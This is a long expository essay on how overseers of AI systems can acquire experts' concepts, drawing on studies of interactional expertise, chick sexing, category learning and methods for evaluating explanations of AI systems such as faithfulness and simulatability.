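An overseer does not need all of an expert's knowledge to judge the expert's work. Anyone with a suitable detector could tell whether a TEA laser worked, even without knowing how to build one. The manager could reject the model's reading because of the letter from the eye clinic. The judge in a debate between AI systems only has to weigh their arguments.

Those methods avoid the need for the expert's understanding, but Collins and Robert Evans argue that a person can also acquire much of it without the practical skill. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about it as fluently as its practitioners do. A community needs both practice and talk to develop its concepts, but Collins and Evans argue that an individual can come to understand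 the practice through immersion in the talk alone. This immersion means talking to practitioners rather than reading books, because that is how a newcomer picks up the great deal of tacit knowledge that fluent conversation requires.

Their examples include peer reviewers, project directors, and sports coaches who do not play the sport. Cardiff University's *Publications* page summarises interviews with two directors of large scientific projects, who had to make technical decisions in sciences in which they had never done research. This is close to an overseer's job, except that such directors have usually done research in some other science.

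Collins based the idea partly on his own experience among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space. He had not studied physics beyond school, according to Physics World, but found he could hold technical conversations with them. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors 4 kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced unwanted noise to the level LIGO needed, and that the greater length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a configuration that puts more light into the instrument and that the large detectors would need. It had not. Collins then asked whether power recycling could introduce noise that the prototype had never shown, and Barish agreed that it could.

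Barish kept his position because he regarded such noise as a technical nuisance, not a fundamental problem. Still, Collins had found a gap in an expert's explanation without being able to do the calculations himself. In his commentary on the exchange, Collins invited readers who had followed Barish's reasoning to guess what he would ask next. He wrote that those who couldn't had less expertise than his clear account of the physics might have made them feel they had.

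### Tests of interactional expertise

Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with the imitation game, the parlour game on which Alan Turing modelled his test for machine intelligence. A judge who belongs to a group questions another member and someone pretending to be one, then tries to tell from their answers which is which. Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, report that judges could not distinguish practitioners from people who had been immersed in the group's language, but could distinguish them from people who had not.

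In one set of tests, blind people were better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind. This fits the theory, because blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives, while most sighted people rarely talk to anyone who is blind. But some participants played several roles, and the analysis treated their results as independent.

In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) adapted the method for research on cognition. Eight blind and eight sighted people described what goes through their minds when they cross a street, once truthfully and once pretending to belong to the other group. Separate judges read the transcripts one at a time and classified each as genuine or pretended. Arsal and colleagues also found evidence that people can acquire tacit knowledge by immersing themselves in the group that has it.

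Collins took the test himself in the mid-2000s. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and Collins and a second physicist in the field answered them. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one was by Collins. Seven could not tell which was his, and the other two thought he was the physicist. The conditions helped him somewhat, because the test excluded mathematical questions and the organisers edited the answers to remove differences of style.

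Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, describes a more elaborate test with eight new questions. Collins and three gravitational-wave physicists answered them, as did three physicists from the same university department who worked in other fields and two social scientists who knew his research. Markers gave each answer from one to four points, so the maximum was 32:

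| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists who knew Collins's research | Marked by two other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Physicists in other fields | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew his research | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

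The gravitational-wave physicists rated Collins nearly as highly as their own colleagues, and well above physicists from the same building. The marks from the two social scientists without any background matter at least as much for overseers, because these markers were in the position of an overseer with only a fluent technical answer to go on. They gave almost the same score to everyone, and could not distinguish the leading specialists from other social scientists. Two physicists from another university, who also marked the answers, did little better. The samples were very small, and Collins was the researcher, a contestant and a marker.

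Collins took a long time to become this fluent. He first interviewed gravitational-wave researchers in 1972. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he went to nearly all their conferences and workshops, and spent more time with them than with any other group, including his fellow sociologists. Collins and Evans describe this as almost a decade of deep immersion before he passed the first test, and no explanation attached to an AI system's answer could replace that immersion.

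Interactional expertise also fades. When Collins marked the second test, he thought the physicists had wrongly answered a question about why one would build a detector underground. He believed the main benefit was protection from changes in air density caused by wind, which had been the accepted view when he was closer to the field. Physicists had since concluded that tiny ripples in the ground were the more serious problem. Collins gave the physicists low marks partly because of mistakes of his own like this one, which he discovered only by asking around.

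Reading the literature is not a reliable substitute for such contact. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking gamma-ray bursts to gravitational waves that he claimed to have detected years earlier. To an outsider it looked like a major discovery. When Collins asked physicists in the field about it, he found that only he had read it, because Weber had lost all credibility with them. Cardiff University's page also summarises Martin Weinel's study of a case with far worse consequences. Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, read some scientific papers on the toxicity of the drug AZT and barred public hospitals from using it against mother-to-child transmission of HIV. Most scientists accepted that the drug worked, and Weinel argues that reading papers had not equipped Mbeki to judge the few who disagreed.

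An overseer therefore doesn't always need an expert's practical skill, but interactional expertise is a realistic alternative only for people who can spend years with a field, such as a regulator's permanent staff. It would also be of limited use to the hospital manager, because Collins and Evans claim only that a person can acquire understanding that shows in conversation. After ten years of talking with ophthalmologists, she might ask excellent questions about the model's reading and still need someone else to tell her whether the vein in the photograph was beaded.

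## Which concepts experts manage to teach novices

Trainee ophthalmologists learn to recognize beaded veins from experts over years, but an overseer usually has only minutes or hours to learn a concept. Research on human teaching gives some idea of which concepts a novice can learn that quickly. It also helps to explain why experts often explain their subject badly.

### What novices see in a physics problem

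Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics and eight physics PhD students to group 24 textbook problems by how similar their solutions would be. Participants could not use pencil and paper.

People in both groups made about eight or nine piles each, and nearly repeated their own piles when they sorted the problems a second time. But the two groups' piles were very different. All eight undergraduates put a problem about a merry-go-round with one about a rotating disk, because both involved things that rotate. Most of the PhD students paired problems that looked nothing alike but depended on the same physical law, such as conservation of energy. The PhD students also took longer over the first sort, spending 45 seconds per problem compared with the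 undergraduates' 30.

Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems in which the objects and the laws varied separately. Two of these problems differed only in the final question but needed different laws. A student who had taken one mechanics course sorted the problems entirely by their objects and wording. He labelled two of them "conservation of energy" because they mentioned energy, although their solutions depended mainly on momentum. A fourth-year physics student sorted by the laws, but split the problems about forces according to the objects in them.

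The researchers asked eight novices and eight graduate students to circle the words that helped them judge how difficult each problem was. The two groups circled many of the same words, and the graduate students' choices were almost always a subset of the novices', so the novices were not simply overlooking the words the experts used. But the experts also inferred features that the text did not state. They read that a block falls and a spring stops it, and concluded that there was a "before and after situation", which suggested a law about energy. Novices almost never mentioned such features.

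This is a problem for explanations that highlight the relevant parts of an input. A novice who receives a physics problem with the important words highlighted may learn only that she had already noticed the right words.

One of the problems shows how much the missing inference can matter. A block falls onto a spring, and the solver must find the spring's maximum compression. An expert thought of energy almost as soon as she read that the block was dropped. The energy the block loses in falling must equal the energy stored in the spring when the block stops. A novice remembered formulas for the block's weight and the spring's force, and set them equal.

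Suppose the block weighs 1 kilogram and falls 1 metre onto a spring that needs 1,000 newtons of force per metre of compression. The novice's equation gives a compression of about 1 centimetre, which is where the block would eventually come to rest. The correct answer is about 15 centimetres. Both of the novice's formulas are true, and an overseer could find them in any textbook. She might still catch the mistake by noticing that the equation leaves out the height of the fall, so it gives the same compression for a fall of 10 metres as for a fall of 1 metre.

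These studies were small, and some compared only one or two people at each level. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh later gave three introductory classes a similar sorting task, using some of the 1981 problems. They concluded that beginners vary much more in expertise than the original study suggested. Some people without a physics degree will therefore sort problems much as a physicist does, and researchers need to identify them before starting an experiment on explanations.

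### What experts leave out

An expert could in principle tell a novice about the missing inferences. In practice, experts skip many of them, along with much else.

Researchers filmed three expert colorectal surgeons performing a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. They then interviewed the surgeons in detail and used the interviews to list 26 steps and 16 points that required thought or a decision. Finally, they checked how many of these each surgeon had mentioned on film:

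| Surgeon | Steps described | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 43% |
| B | 30% | 25% |
| C | 26% | 38% |

A trainee in the room could have seen some of the unspoken steps, so these percentages understate what she might have learned. But watching would not have shown her the surgeon's decisions, such as which sign made him change course or what he had considered and rejected. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) likewise reports that experts in many fields often leave out critical information about their judgements and decisions.

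Experts omit information when they describe a task, and the usual explanation is automation. A surgeon who has performed a procedure hundreds of times no longer has to think about most of it, and so does not think to mention it. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) gives this explanation in its study of how surgeons teach cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut in the neck that lets a patient breathe.

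The colonoscopy results are more encouraging about tacit knowledge than they first appear, because the complete list of steps came from interviews with the same three surgeons. They could state the missing steps when someone asked in the right way, so much of what they had left out was what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge. The list cannot show how much the surgeons knew but did not manage to say even in the interviews.

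Different experts also leave out different things. In similar work on basic skills such as stitching a wound and splinting a hand, surgeons omitted an average of 27% to 40% of the steps, depending on the skill. All three surgeons interviewed about a skill agreed on only 30% to 48% of its steps. Asking several experts can therefore fill some of the gaps. If each of three surgeons left out a third of the steps independently of the others, all three would miss only one step in 27. The real figure is probably higher, because a step that is automatic for one surgeon is often automatic for her colleagues too.

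### The curse of expertise

Experts often can't tell what beginners find hard, which makes it harder for them to notice what they have left out. OpenSesame, a company that sells online courses, describes an experiment by Pamela Hinds in the late 1990s in which people predicted how long beginners would take to learn tasks such as using voicemail. The more expert the person, the more they underestimated the time. Hinds called this the curse of expertise, and prompts designed to correct the bias did not help.

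A similar bias affects judgements about simple facts. *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* reports four experiments in which people studied trivia questions and estimated what percentage of novices would know each answer. The participants' own knowledge distorted their estimates, partly because they had few reliable clues to what other people know and used what they knew themselves as a substitute.

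Expertise can even make people less accurate judges of beginners' work, as Larson and Billeter (2017) found in *Adaptation and Fallibility in Experts' Judgments of Novice Performers*. This matters for competitions, which often choose accomplished performers as judges. Larson and Billeter draw on adaptation-level theory, which holds that people judge what they see against the level they are used to, so two beginners may sound equally bad to a concert pianist.

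These biases also make it harder for an expert to notice what a learner has missed, because the expert may not expect the gap. After teaching the manager about beading, an ophthalmologist would do better to test her on new photographs than to judge her understanding from their conversation.

### When the beginner is the better teacher

If experts explain badly, perhaps overseers should learn from people who have only just learned the subject. Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001), in *Bothered by Abstraction*, tested this with an electronic circuit-wiring task. Experts and beginners wrote or gave instructions for novices, and the experts' instructions contained more abstract and advanced statements, and fewer concrete ones, than the beginners' did.

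In a second study, novices taught by beginners performed the task better than novices taught by experts, and reported fewer problems with the instructions. But on a different task in the same field, those taught by experts did better. Hinds and colleagues suggest that the experts' abstract concepts, which had hindered the novices at first, helped them apply what they had learned to the new task.

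Beginners taught better for the first task and experts for the second, so testing only one task would have been misleading. Evaluations of AI explanations could easily mislead in the same way. If overseers rate explanations by clarity, or researchers measure only how well people handle the case described, a concrete explanation will probably score better than an abstract one. The concrete explanation is the right choice for a manager who will only ever judge one photograph, but if she has to judge a new one every day, she may be better off with the abstract explanation, even though she finds it harder to follow.

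### Interviewing experts to recover what they omit

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out how skilled people think while they work. *Development and application of a multi-modal task analysis to support intelligent tutoring* (Skinner, Diller and colleagues, 2018) describes several versions. In some, experts think aloud while doing a task, and in others they watch a recording of themselves afterwards and comment on it play by play. The aim is to capture decisions that an observer cannot see and the concepts behind them. When the purpose is training, the analyst also collects common mistakes, useful hints and the cues that should prompt each action.

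To learn how an ophthalmologist recognizes venous beading, an interviewer might show her two photographs, one of a beaded vein and one of a healthy vein, and ask which is which. The interviewer would then ask where she looked first, what would have changed her mind, and which healthy veins her trainees most often mistake for beaded ones. She might answer that places where an artery crosses a vein mislead them, which she might never have mentioned without being asked. Every later explanation can then include this detail.

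Training based on such interviews appears to work better than training whose content is chosen in other ways. A meta-analysis found a large average benefit, with a Hedges's g of 0.871, which means the two groups' average scores differed by 0.871 standard deviations. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the average person trained with cognitive task analysis would do better than about 81% of the comparison group.

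The benefit varied considerably with the method of analysis and the setting, and there were fairly few controlled studies. The studies also compared job-training courses. An overseer who reads one paragraph beside an AI system's answer gets much less teaching and usually no practice, so she will probably benefit less.

Interviews also suit some skills less well than others. Skinner and colleagues wanted to build a computer tutor for robotic surgery, which requires surgeons to think, perceive and move precisely at the same time. They argue that existing forms of cognitive task analysis may not be enough for such a skill, so they extended the method to record what surgeons see, feel and do with their hands as well as what they think.

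### One minute of instruction on day-old chicks

Recognising a beaded vein is mostly a perceptual skill, and one of the best-known experiments on teaching such a skill is about telling male chicks from female ones. Hatcheries that sell egg-laying hens want to separate the two as early as possible, because males eat feed and never lay. Visible differences, such as the rooster's comb, appear only after about a month. In the 1920s, Japanese specialists discovered how to tell the sexes apart within hours of hatching by opening the chick's vent and looking at a bump about the size of a pinhead, called the bead. Professionals can sort around 1,000 chicks an hour this way, looking at each bead for about half a second.

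Many philosophers and psychologists have treated chick sexing as a model case of knowledge that people cannot state. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, notes that expert sexers often claim to have no idea how they decide. They say they look at the chick and see whether it is male or female.

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out what the experts see. Biederman had failed, on and off for almost 20 years, to find the difference between the sexes in a published set of 18 photographs. He and Shiffrar then met Heimer Carlson, who had sexed some 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area in each photograph. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the male's bead bulged outwards, while the female's was flat or curved inwards. They sketched the two shapes, and Carlson agreed that the sketch showed the difference.

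They turned this into a single page of instructions with simple drawings, which took about a minute to read. They explained how to find the bead between or just above two large side lobes. They wrote that male beads look round and full, like a ball or a watermelon, while female beads look flat or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree.

The participants were 36 students and academics with no experience of chicks. They first sorted the 18 photographs by intuition, knowing that half were male. Half of the participants then read the instructions, and everyone sorted the same photographs again in a different order. Nobody found out which answers had been right. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, sorted the photographs as well:

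| Who sorted the photographs | Share correct | Expected share if the types were as common as in real flocks |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professional sexers | 72% | 84.1% |

Novices who sorted the photographs twice without reading the instructions did slightly worse the second time, falling from 59.0% to 54.1%, so practice with the pictures does not explain the gain. The instructed novices also tended to have trouble with the same photographs as the experts. The correlation between the two groups' scores on each picture rose from 0.21 before instruction to 0.82 after it. This is good evidence that the novices had begun to use something close to the experts' category, and had not merely become more careful.

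The photographs are the main reason to doubt that a minute of reading made novices better than professionals. They were in black and white, and a researcher had originally chosen them to illustrate rare and difficult types. Most of the professionals had reservations about judging from pictures at all. With live chicks, they could press gently on the bead to see how its shape changed, and they reported a top accuracy of 99.4%.

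The choice of photographs also favoured the instructions. Biederman and Shiffrar found their rule by studying the same 18 photographs they later used in the test, and they did not try it on any others. A rule that fits one set of photographs well will often fit a new set less well. The novices could not have memorised the answers, because they were not given them, but testing whether the rule transfers would have required new photographs.

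Even 90% accuracy would be far too low for the job. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers one cent for each chick they sorted correctly and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right more than 97.2% of the time to earn anything. The professionals said they had reached 95% accuracy after an average of 2.4 months, but some needed several more years to learn all the rare types, in which the shape of the bead is misleading or hard to see. The instructions seem to have conveyed the part of the concept that covers ordinary cases. An overseer with that knowledge could usefully question a model's answers on typical chicks, but would be least reliable on unusual ones, where the model might also be most likely to make mistakes.

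Still, the experiment is a strong counterexample to the idea that if experts can't state what they know, nobody can explain it. None of the professionals remembered seeing a simple diagram like the one on the instruction sheet. They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked their work. A few of them already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", so anyone who asked them and knew which part of the bird they meant could have learned part of the rule.

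Biederman and Shiffrar think the instructions worked because they described the difference between a bulge and a hollow. A bulge looks like a bulge from almost any angle, and people tell the two apart quickly and accurately, but they are slow and inaccurate at judging length or degree of curvature. The same approach works for seven tanks in a drawing they reproduce from an army training study. All three Warsaw Pact tanks have a turret with a completely rounded rear and none of the four NATO tanks does, so one sentence is enough to sort them.

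Venous beading looks less promising, because people are poor at judgements such as how much a vein may vary in width. Telling her where to look would remove one difficulty, but she would still have to make that judgement.

### Categories that no simple rule describes

The psychologists Gregory Ashby and Todd Maddox study this difference with artificial categories. In *Human Category Learning* (2005), they distinguish rule-based categories, which a learner can describe in words, from information-integration categories, which require combining two or more dimensions in a way that is hard to describe.

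Their experiments often use discs whose stripes vary in width and tilt. Suppose each property runs from 0 to 10. In a rule-based task, discs with a width below 5 might belong to category A and the rest to category B. A teacher can say "A has narrow stripes", and after seeing a few discs near the border, the learner can sort nearly all the discs.

In an information-integration task, a disc might belong to category A whenever its stripes have a higher score for tilt than for width. A disc with a tilt of 5 is then in A if its width is 3 and in B if its width is 6. On a graph of tilt against width, the border between the categories is a diagonal line. The rule is easy to write as a comparison of two numbers, but a person looking at a disc doesn't see the numbers and can't tell at a glance whether its stripes are "more tilted than they are wide".

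A learner who wants a rule she can put into words will probably settle for something simpler, such as "steep stripes mean A". If all combinations of width and tilt are equally common, this rule is right 75% of the time. It fails on half of the discs where both scores are high and half of those where both are low. Practice in applying the rule would not raise her accuracy above 75%, but she would do well enough to believe that she had understood the category, and an explanation that gave her the rule would seem to have worked.

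Ashby and Maddox report that to learn information-integration categories, people need to guess and find out immediately whether they were right, over hundreds of examples. They learn less if the feedback comes several seconds late, or if they see each disc with its label instead of guessing. People learn rule-based categories well under either condition. Ashby and Maddox conclude that the brain has two learning systems, one that tests explicit rules and one that gradually connects what people see with how they respond. Other psychologists argue that a single system could produce the same results, because the two tasks also differ in difficulty.

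Both theories lead to much the same advice for teaching. An explanation in words can convey a rule, but people need practice with feedback to learn a category that has no simple rule. An AI system that attaches labelled photographs to its answer gives the manager examples but no chance to guess first. She would probably learn more if the system hid its answer until she had made her own guess.

Examples can also prepare learners better than a definition when a category is ill-defined. In one experiment with such categories, learners without preparation needed an average of 8.2 rounds of practice to reach the required standard. Those who first received a definition needed 6.8, and those who first studied examples needed 5.9. Since the definition still helped, even a rough verbal description may be worth giving first in a subject where practice takes a lot of time or effort.

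Many expert concepts probably contain both kinds of category. Chick sexers use a simple rule about shape for most birds and appear to match the rest against types they remember. With physics problems, however, the rule is easy to state but it is hard to recognise when it applies. A student can learn to recite the law of conservation of energy, but she has to infer for herself that a situation has a clear beginning and end and that no energy escapes in between.

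### Telling and showing

If a concept does have a rule, teachers can either state it or let learners work it out from demonstrations. Several experiments have compared the two.

Chopra, Tessler and Goodman (2019), in *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet*, had one person learn a made-up category from labelled examples and then describe it to a second person in a text chat. The second person saw none of those examples but sorted new ones almost as well as the first. For rules of this kind, the first person could convey nearly everything they had learned in words. They also passed on their mistakes, since a student who depends on a description cannot easily tell that the teacher has misunderstood.

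Sumers and colleagues (2023), in *Show or Tell?*, assigned teachers to use either words or demonstrations. Their first experiment, with 416 participants, varied how complex the concept was. Language worked better than demonstration when the concept was complex. A teacher who used words could state the rule directly, for example by naming a shape and a colour, but when a teacher pointed to good and bad examples, the learner had to infer the rule from them.

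A second experiment, with 568 participants, tested this explanation by removing the features of the objects from the teachers' screens. Teaching through language became much worse, while teaching by demonstration was hardly affected. The advantage of words therefore depends on having features to name. Everyone in these experiments already knew the words for the relevant shapes and colours. The manager has no such vocabulary for the many ways a vein can be uneven, so she should expect to learn less from words alone than these learners did.

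Words can also help people learn physical skills. In *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, Morgan and colleagues (2015) had 184 people learn to strike sharp flakes from a stone, as human ancestors did about 2.5 million years ago. The participants formed chains in which each person learned from the one before. Some groups had only finished flakes to study, others watched someone make them, and the rest were taught. The teaching ranged from simple help, such as adjusting the learner's grip, through gestures to full speech.

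Across six measures of performance, people learned to make stone flakes better with teaching, particularly with speech. Watching someone make flakes gave no clear improvement over studying the finished product. A novice may see every blow and still not know which features matter, much as Biederman spent years looking at the right photographs without finding the bead. A few words can direct attention to the angle of the stone or the place to hit. But the participants were all beginners, and the experiment does not show that speech could replace the long practice a skilled toolmaker needs.

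| Type of concept | What conveys it | How well | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual category with one clear difference in shape | A page of instructions that shows where to look and what to look for | Novices rose from 60.5% to 84%, well below professionals' accuracy on live chicks | Biederman and Shiffrar; one set of 18 difficult photographs, also used to find the rule |
| Rule about features that already have names | A verbal description | Almost as well as learning from examples, and better than demonstration for complex rules | Chopra and colleagues; Sumers and colleagues; artificial categories |
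| Procedure with many steps and decisions | Training based on detailed interviews with experts | Large average benefit over other training, but it varies widely | Meta-analysis of a fairly small number of controlled studies |
| Abstract principle that the learner must recognise in new situations | Long study; abstract instruction from experts may help with related tasks | Many novices still sort problems by their objects after a semester | Chi and colleagues, small samples; Hinds and colleagues, a circuit-wiring task |
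| Category that combines several dimensions without a simple rule | Many examples, with a guess and immediate feedback each time | Gradual improvement; a simple verbal rule can leave the learner stuck at a moderate score | Ashby and Maddox; artificial categories |
| Physical skill | Spoken teaching together with practice | Better than watching alone, at beginner level | Morgan and colleagues; 184 people making stone flakes |

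## How the quality of an explanation is measured

Biederman and Shiffrar judged their page of instructions by how well people sorted chicks after reading it. Evaluations of AI explanations often use other measures, such as whether readers liked the explanation, how it compares with what an expert would have said, or whether it matches the model's behaviour. An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another, so the claim that it "works" means little unless we know who did which task and how the researchers scored it.

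### Asking readers for ratings

The simplest method is to ask readers how clear, satisfying or trustworthy they find an explanation and average their answers.

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 participants to compare two kinds of explanation for why a system had classified a product review as fake or genuine. One kind highlighted the words that most affected a classifier's decision. The other gave reasons in plain language, such as a contradiction in the reviewer's story. A language model wrote these reasons from a prompt based on interviews with ten people about how they recognise fake reviews. Participants rated the two kinds against each other on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (plain language much better).

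The language explanations were rated better on all six qualities. Their average scores were highest for satisfaction (1.33) and understandability (1.31), and lowest for how little mental effort they took (0.83).

However, participants hardly distinguished between most of these qualities. The correlation between satisfaction and understandability was about 0.99, and between trust and support for decisions about 0.96. Only mental effort correlated weakly with the other five (0.21 to 0.35). People who liked an explanation apparently gave it high marks for nearly everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. The understandability score is therefore not separate evidence that anyone understood more. Naveed and colleagues kept the six scales because earlier research treats them as distinct, but they call the distinctions provisional.

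The study did not measure whether participants got better at recognising fake reviews, or whether the explanations gave the classifier's actual reasons. The prompts also favoured high ratings by instructing the language model to be convincing and trustworthy, and to mention clues that people already associate with fake reviews. Some of those clues are misleading. One interviewee had trusted a fake review because its wording was plain and repetitive. Readers may find an explanation satisfying because it repeats their mistaken assumptions.

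Ratings are still useful for finding explanations that people consider too confusing or tiring to read.

### The illusion of understanding

Even readers who answer carefully tend to overestimate how much they understand. *Understanding, fast and shallow* summarises the best-known evidence, which comes from experiments by Rozenblit and Keil (2002). Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.

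Next, participants wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their scores were lower than at the start. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later studies found the illusion in experts and children too.

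One possible cause of the illusion of understanding is that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works but only wants to know how to connect a phone to it. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that explanations themselves make people prone to the illusion, because learners who understand what they can observe assume they also understand the underlying mechanism.

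AI systems could make this worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that people may feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system, and that they may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they trust its source. This causal argument is plausible, but it would take an experiment to measure the size of the effect for a particular system.

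An evaluator could reduce the illusion by asking the manager, before she rates her understanding, to explain how she would tell a beaded vein from an ordinary uneven one. If she gets stuck, she has found a gap she would otherwise have missed. But she could answer well just by remembering the definition, so she still needs a test with photographs.

### Comparing an explanation with expert reasoning

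Some researchers leave the reader out and ask whether an explanation gives the reasons an expert would give. Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026), in *T-FIX*, call this expert alignment. They built an automatic test of it for seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine. One task is to predict whether a patient will soon develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The scoring works as follows:

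1. Specialists agree on a list of criteria for the task, starting from a draft that a language model has compiled from the literature. One criterion for sepsis is that people over 65 are at greater risk.
2. A second language model, the evaluator, splits the explanation into single claims. It discards claims that the patient's data do not support or that do not help to explain the prediction.
3. The evaluator groups the remaining claims by criterion and scores how well each group matches its criterion: 1 for a complete match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none.
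4. Each claim receives the highest score of any group it belongs to. Discarded claims and claims that fit no criterion receive 0. The score for the explanation is the average over all its claims.

For example, an explanation with five claims that score 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 gets 0.5 overall. The claim that a patient is at risk because she is 72 would match the age criterion completely. The claim that a 37-year-old patient is not at risk would also match completely, because it applies the same criterion correctly.

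With a simple prompt, GPT-5.2-Pro's explanations had an average expert alignment score of about 0.9 for recognising emotions in online comments, but only 0.425 for sepsis. Across models, most correlations between expert alignment and prediction accuracy were weak or not statistically significant. An overseer therefore can't assume that an answer is more likely to be right because its explanation uses an expert's criteria.

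The scores are based only on what a model wrote, not on how it reached its prediction, so they do not establish Havaldar and colleagues' conclusion that today's best models do not appear to rely on expert reasoning. The validation was also small. Annotators with training in machine learning checked 35 examples, and only a few specialists helped to write and check the criteria for each field.

If ophthalmologists wrote a similar list for retinal photographs, an explanation that cited venous beading could score highly without helping the manager see it. It could score highly even if there was no beading, because an evaluator that can't read the photograph itself can't discard the false claim. Tests of how a model responds to a newly coined word also involve no human learner.

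### Comparing an explanation with the model

Measures of faithfulness compare an explanation with the process that produced the model's answer. That process is hard to observe directly, so researchers usually test whether the explanation allows a person or another model to predict the answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes a common method in which researchers train a second model to predict the first model's answers from its explanations. They consider the explanations more faithful when these predictions are more accurate.

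An explanation of numerical predictions can be a simple formula. In *Transferable XAI*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) explained predictions of health risk by multiplying each of a patient's measurements, such as age or blood sugar, by a weight and adding up the results. They chose the weights that minimized the average squared difference between the formula's predictions and the AI system's. If the system gave a patient a risk score of 40 and the formula gave 37, the squared difference would be 9.

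Even if the formula's results closely match the system's, the two may work differently, because different calculations can produce the same results. A faithful explanation may also be unusable. Chen and colleagues point out that the complete list of a model's weights is perfectly faithful by definition, but a person could hardly predict anything from it.

A faithful explanation may also show that the AI's reading was based on a bad reason, such as the date that one old camera prints on its photographs. The manager would then have grounds to reject the reading but would not learn a medical concept.

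### Predicting the model's answers

Simulatability measures whether people can use an explanation to predict the model's answer. Testing them on the case the explanation describes is too easy, because the explanation may reveal the answer. Chen and colleagues therefore used counterfactuals, which are new inputs related to the original one.

In one example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca, explaining that people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it gave the opposite answer. The explanation sounded reasonable but gave the reader a false idea of how the model would behave.

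To test explanations systematically, Chen and colleagues had language models write up to ten related questions for each one. Human annotators decided whether the explanation implied an answer to each question, using common knowledge to fill gaps. The researchers discarded the questions for which it implied no answer, and calculated precision from the rest:

precision = (1 / |C*|) × Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)]

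Here C* is the set of remaining questions and |C*| is how many there are. For each question x′ in the set, h(x′) is the answer the annotator expects and o(x′) is the answer the model gives. The term in square brackets is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. If an explanation implies answers to eight of ten questions, and the model gives six of those answers, precision is 6/8, or 0.75.

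An explanation could score well by applying only to a few nearly identical questions, so the researchers also measured generality, which is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of questions in C*. "Humans do not consume meat" applies to more varied questions than "Muslims do not consume pork", so it is more general.

On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, average precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, depending on whether the model explained its answer before or after giving it. Random guessing would give 50%. The models are old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the relationships between the measures still matter for evaluation.

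Annotators also rated how plausible each explanation was, meaning how factually correct and logical it seemed. Plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.01 to 0.02). Disagreement between raters doesn't explain this, because the correlation between different people's plausibility ratings was almost 0.4. Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not help them predict its answers.

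High precision also does not mean that the model is right, since someone who predicted a model perfectly would reproduce all its mistakes. In a second task, models predicted which of two replies people would prefer. They were right only 66.7% of the time, but their explanations had a precision of 89%.

The results depend on which questions the researchers ask, and people can disagree about what an explanation implies. For example, one explanation compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans. Some annotators thought it implied an answer to whether turtles can outlive sharks, because it showed that the model compares lifespans. Others thought it didn't.

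Open-ended tasks such as writing a summary are harder to score, because a reader can rarely predict the model's exact words. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) lets the reader infer a set of possible outputs and counts a success if the model's actual output falls within it. A vague explanation that rules nothing out would succeed every time, so the test includes only inputs for which the explanation narrows the possibilities considerably.

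Wang and colleagues tested both prediction and memory. In an experiment with 400 participants, people learned how an AI system predicted one outcome, such as diabetes, and then had to understand its predictions of a related one, such as heart disease. Different groups received different explanations for the second outcome, or none. They estimated the system's predictions in a series of cases, first without and then with the explanation, and afterwards saw the correct values. At the end they typed in the weights from memory. The researchers scored each weight by its percentage error:

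recall error = |recalled weight − actual weight| / |actual weight| × 100%

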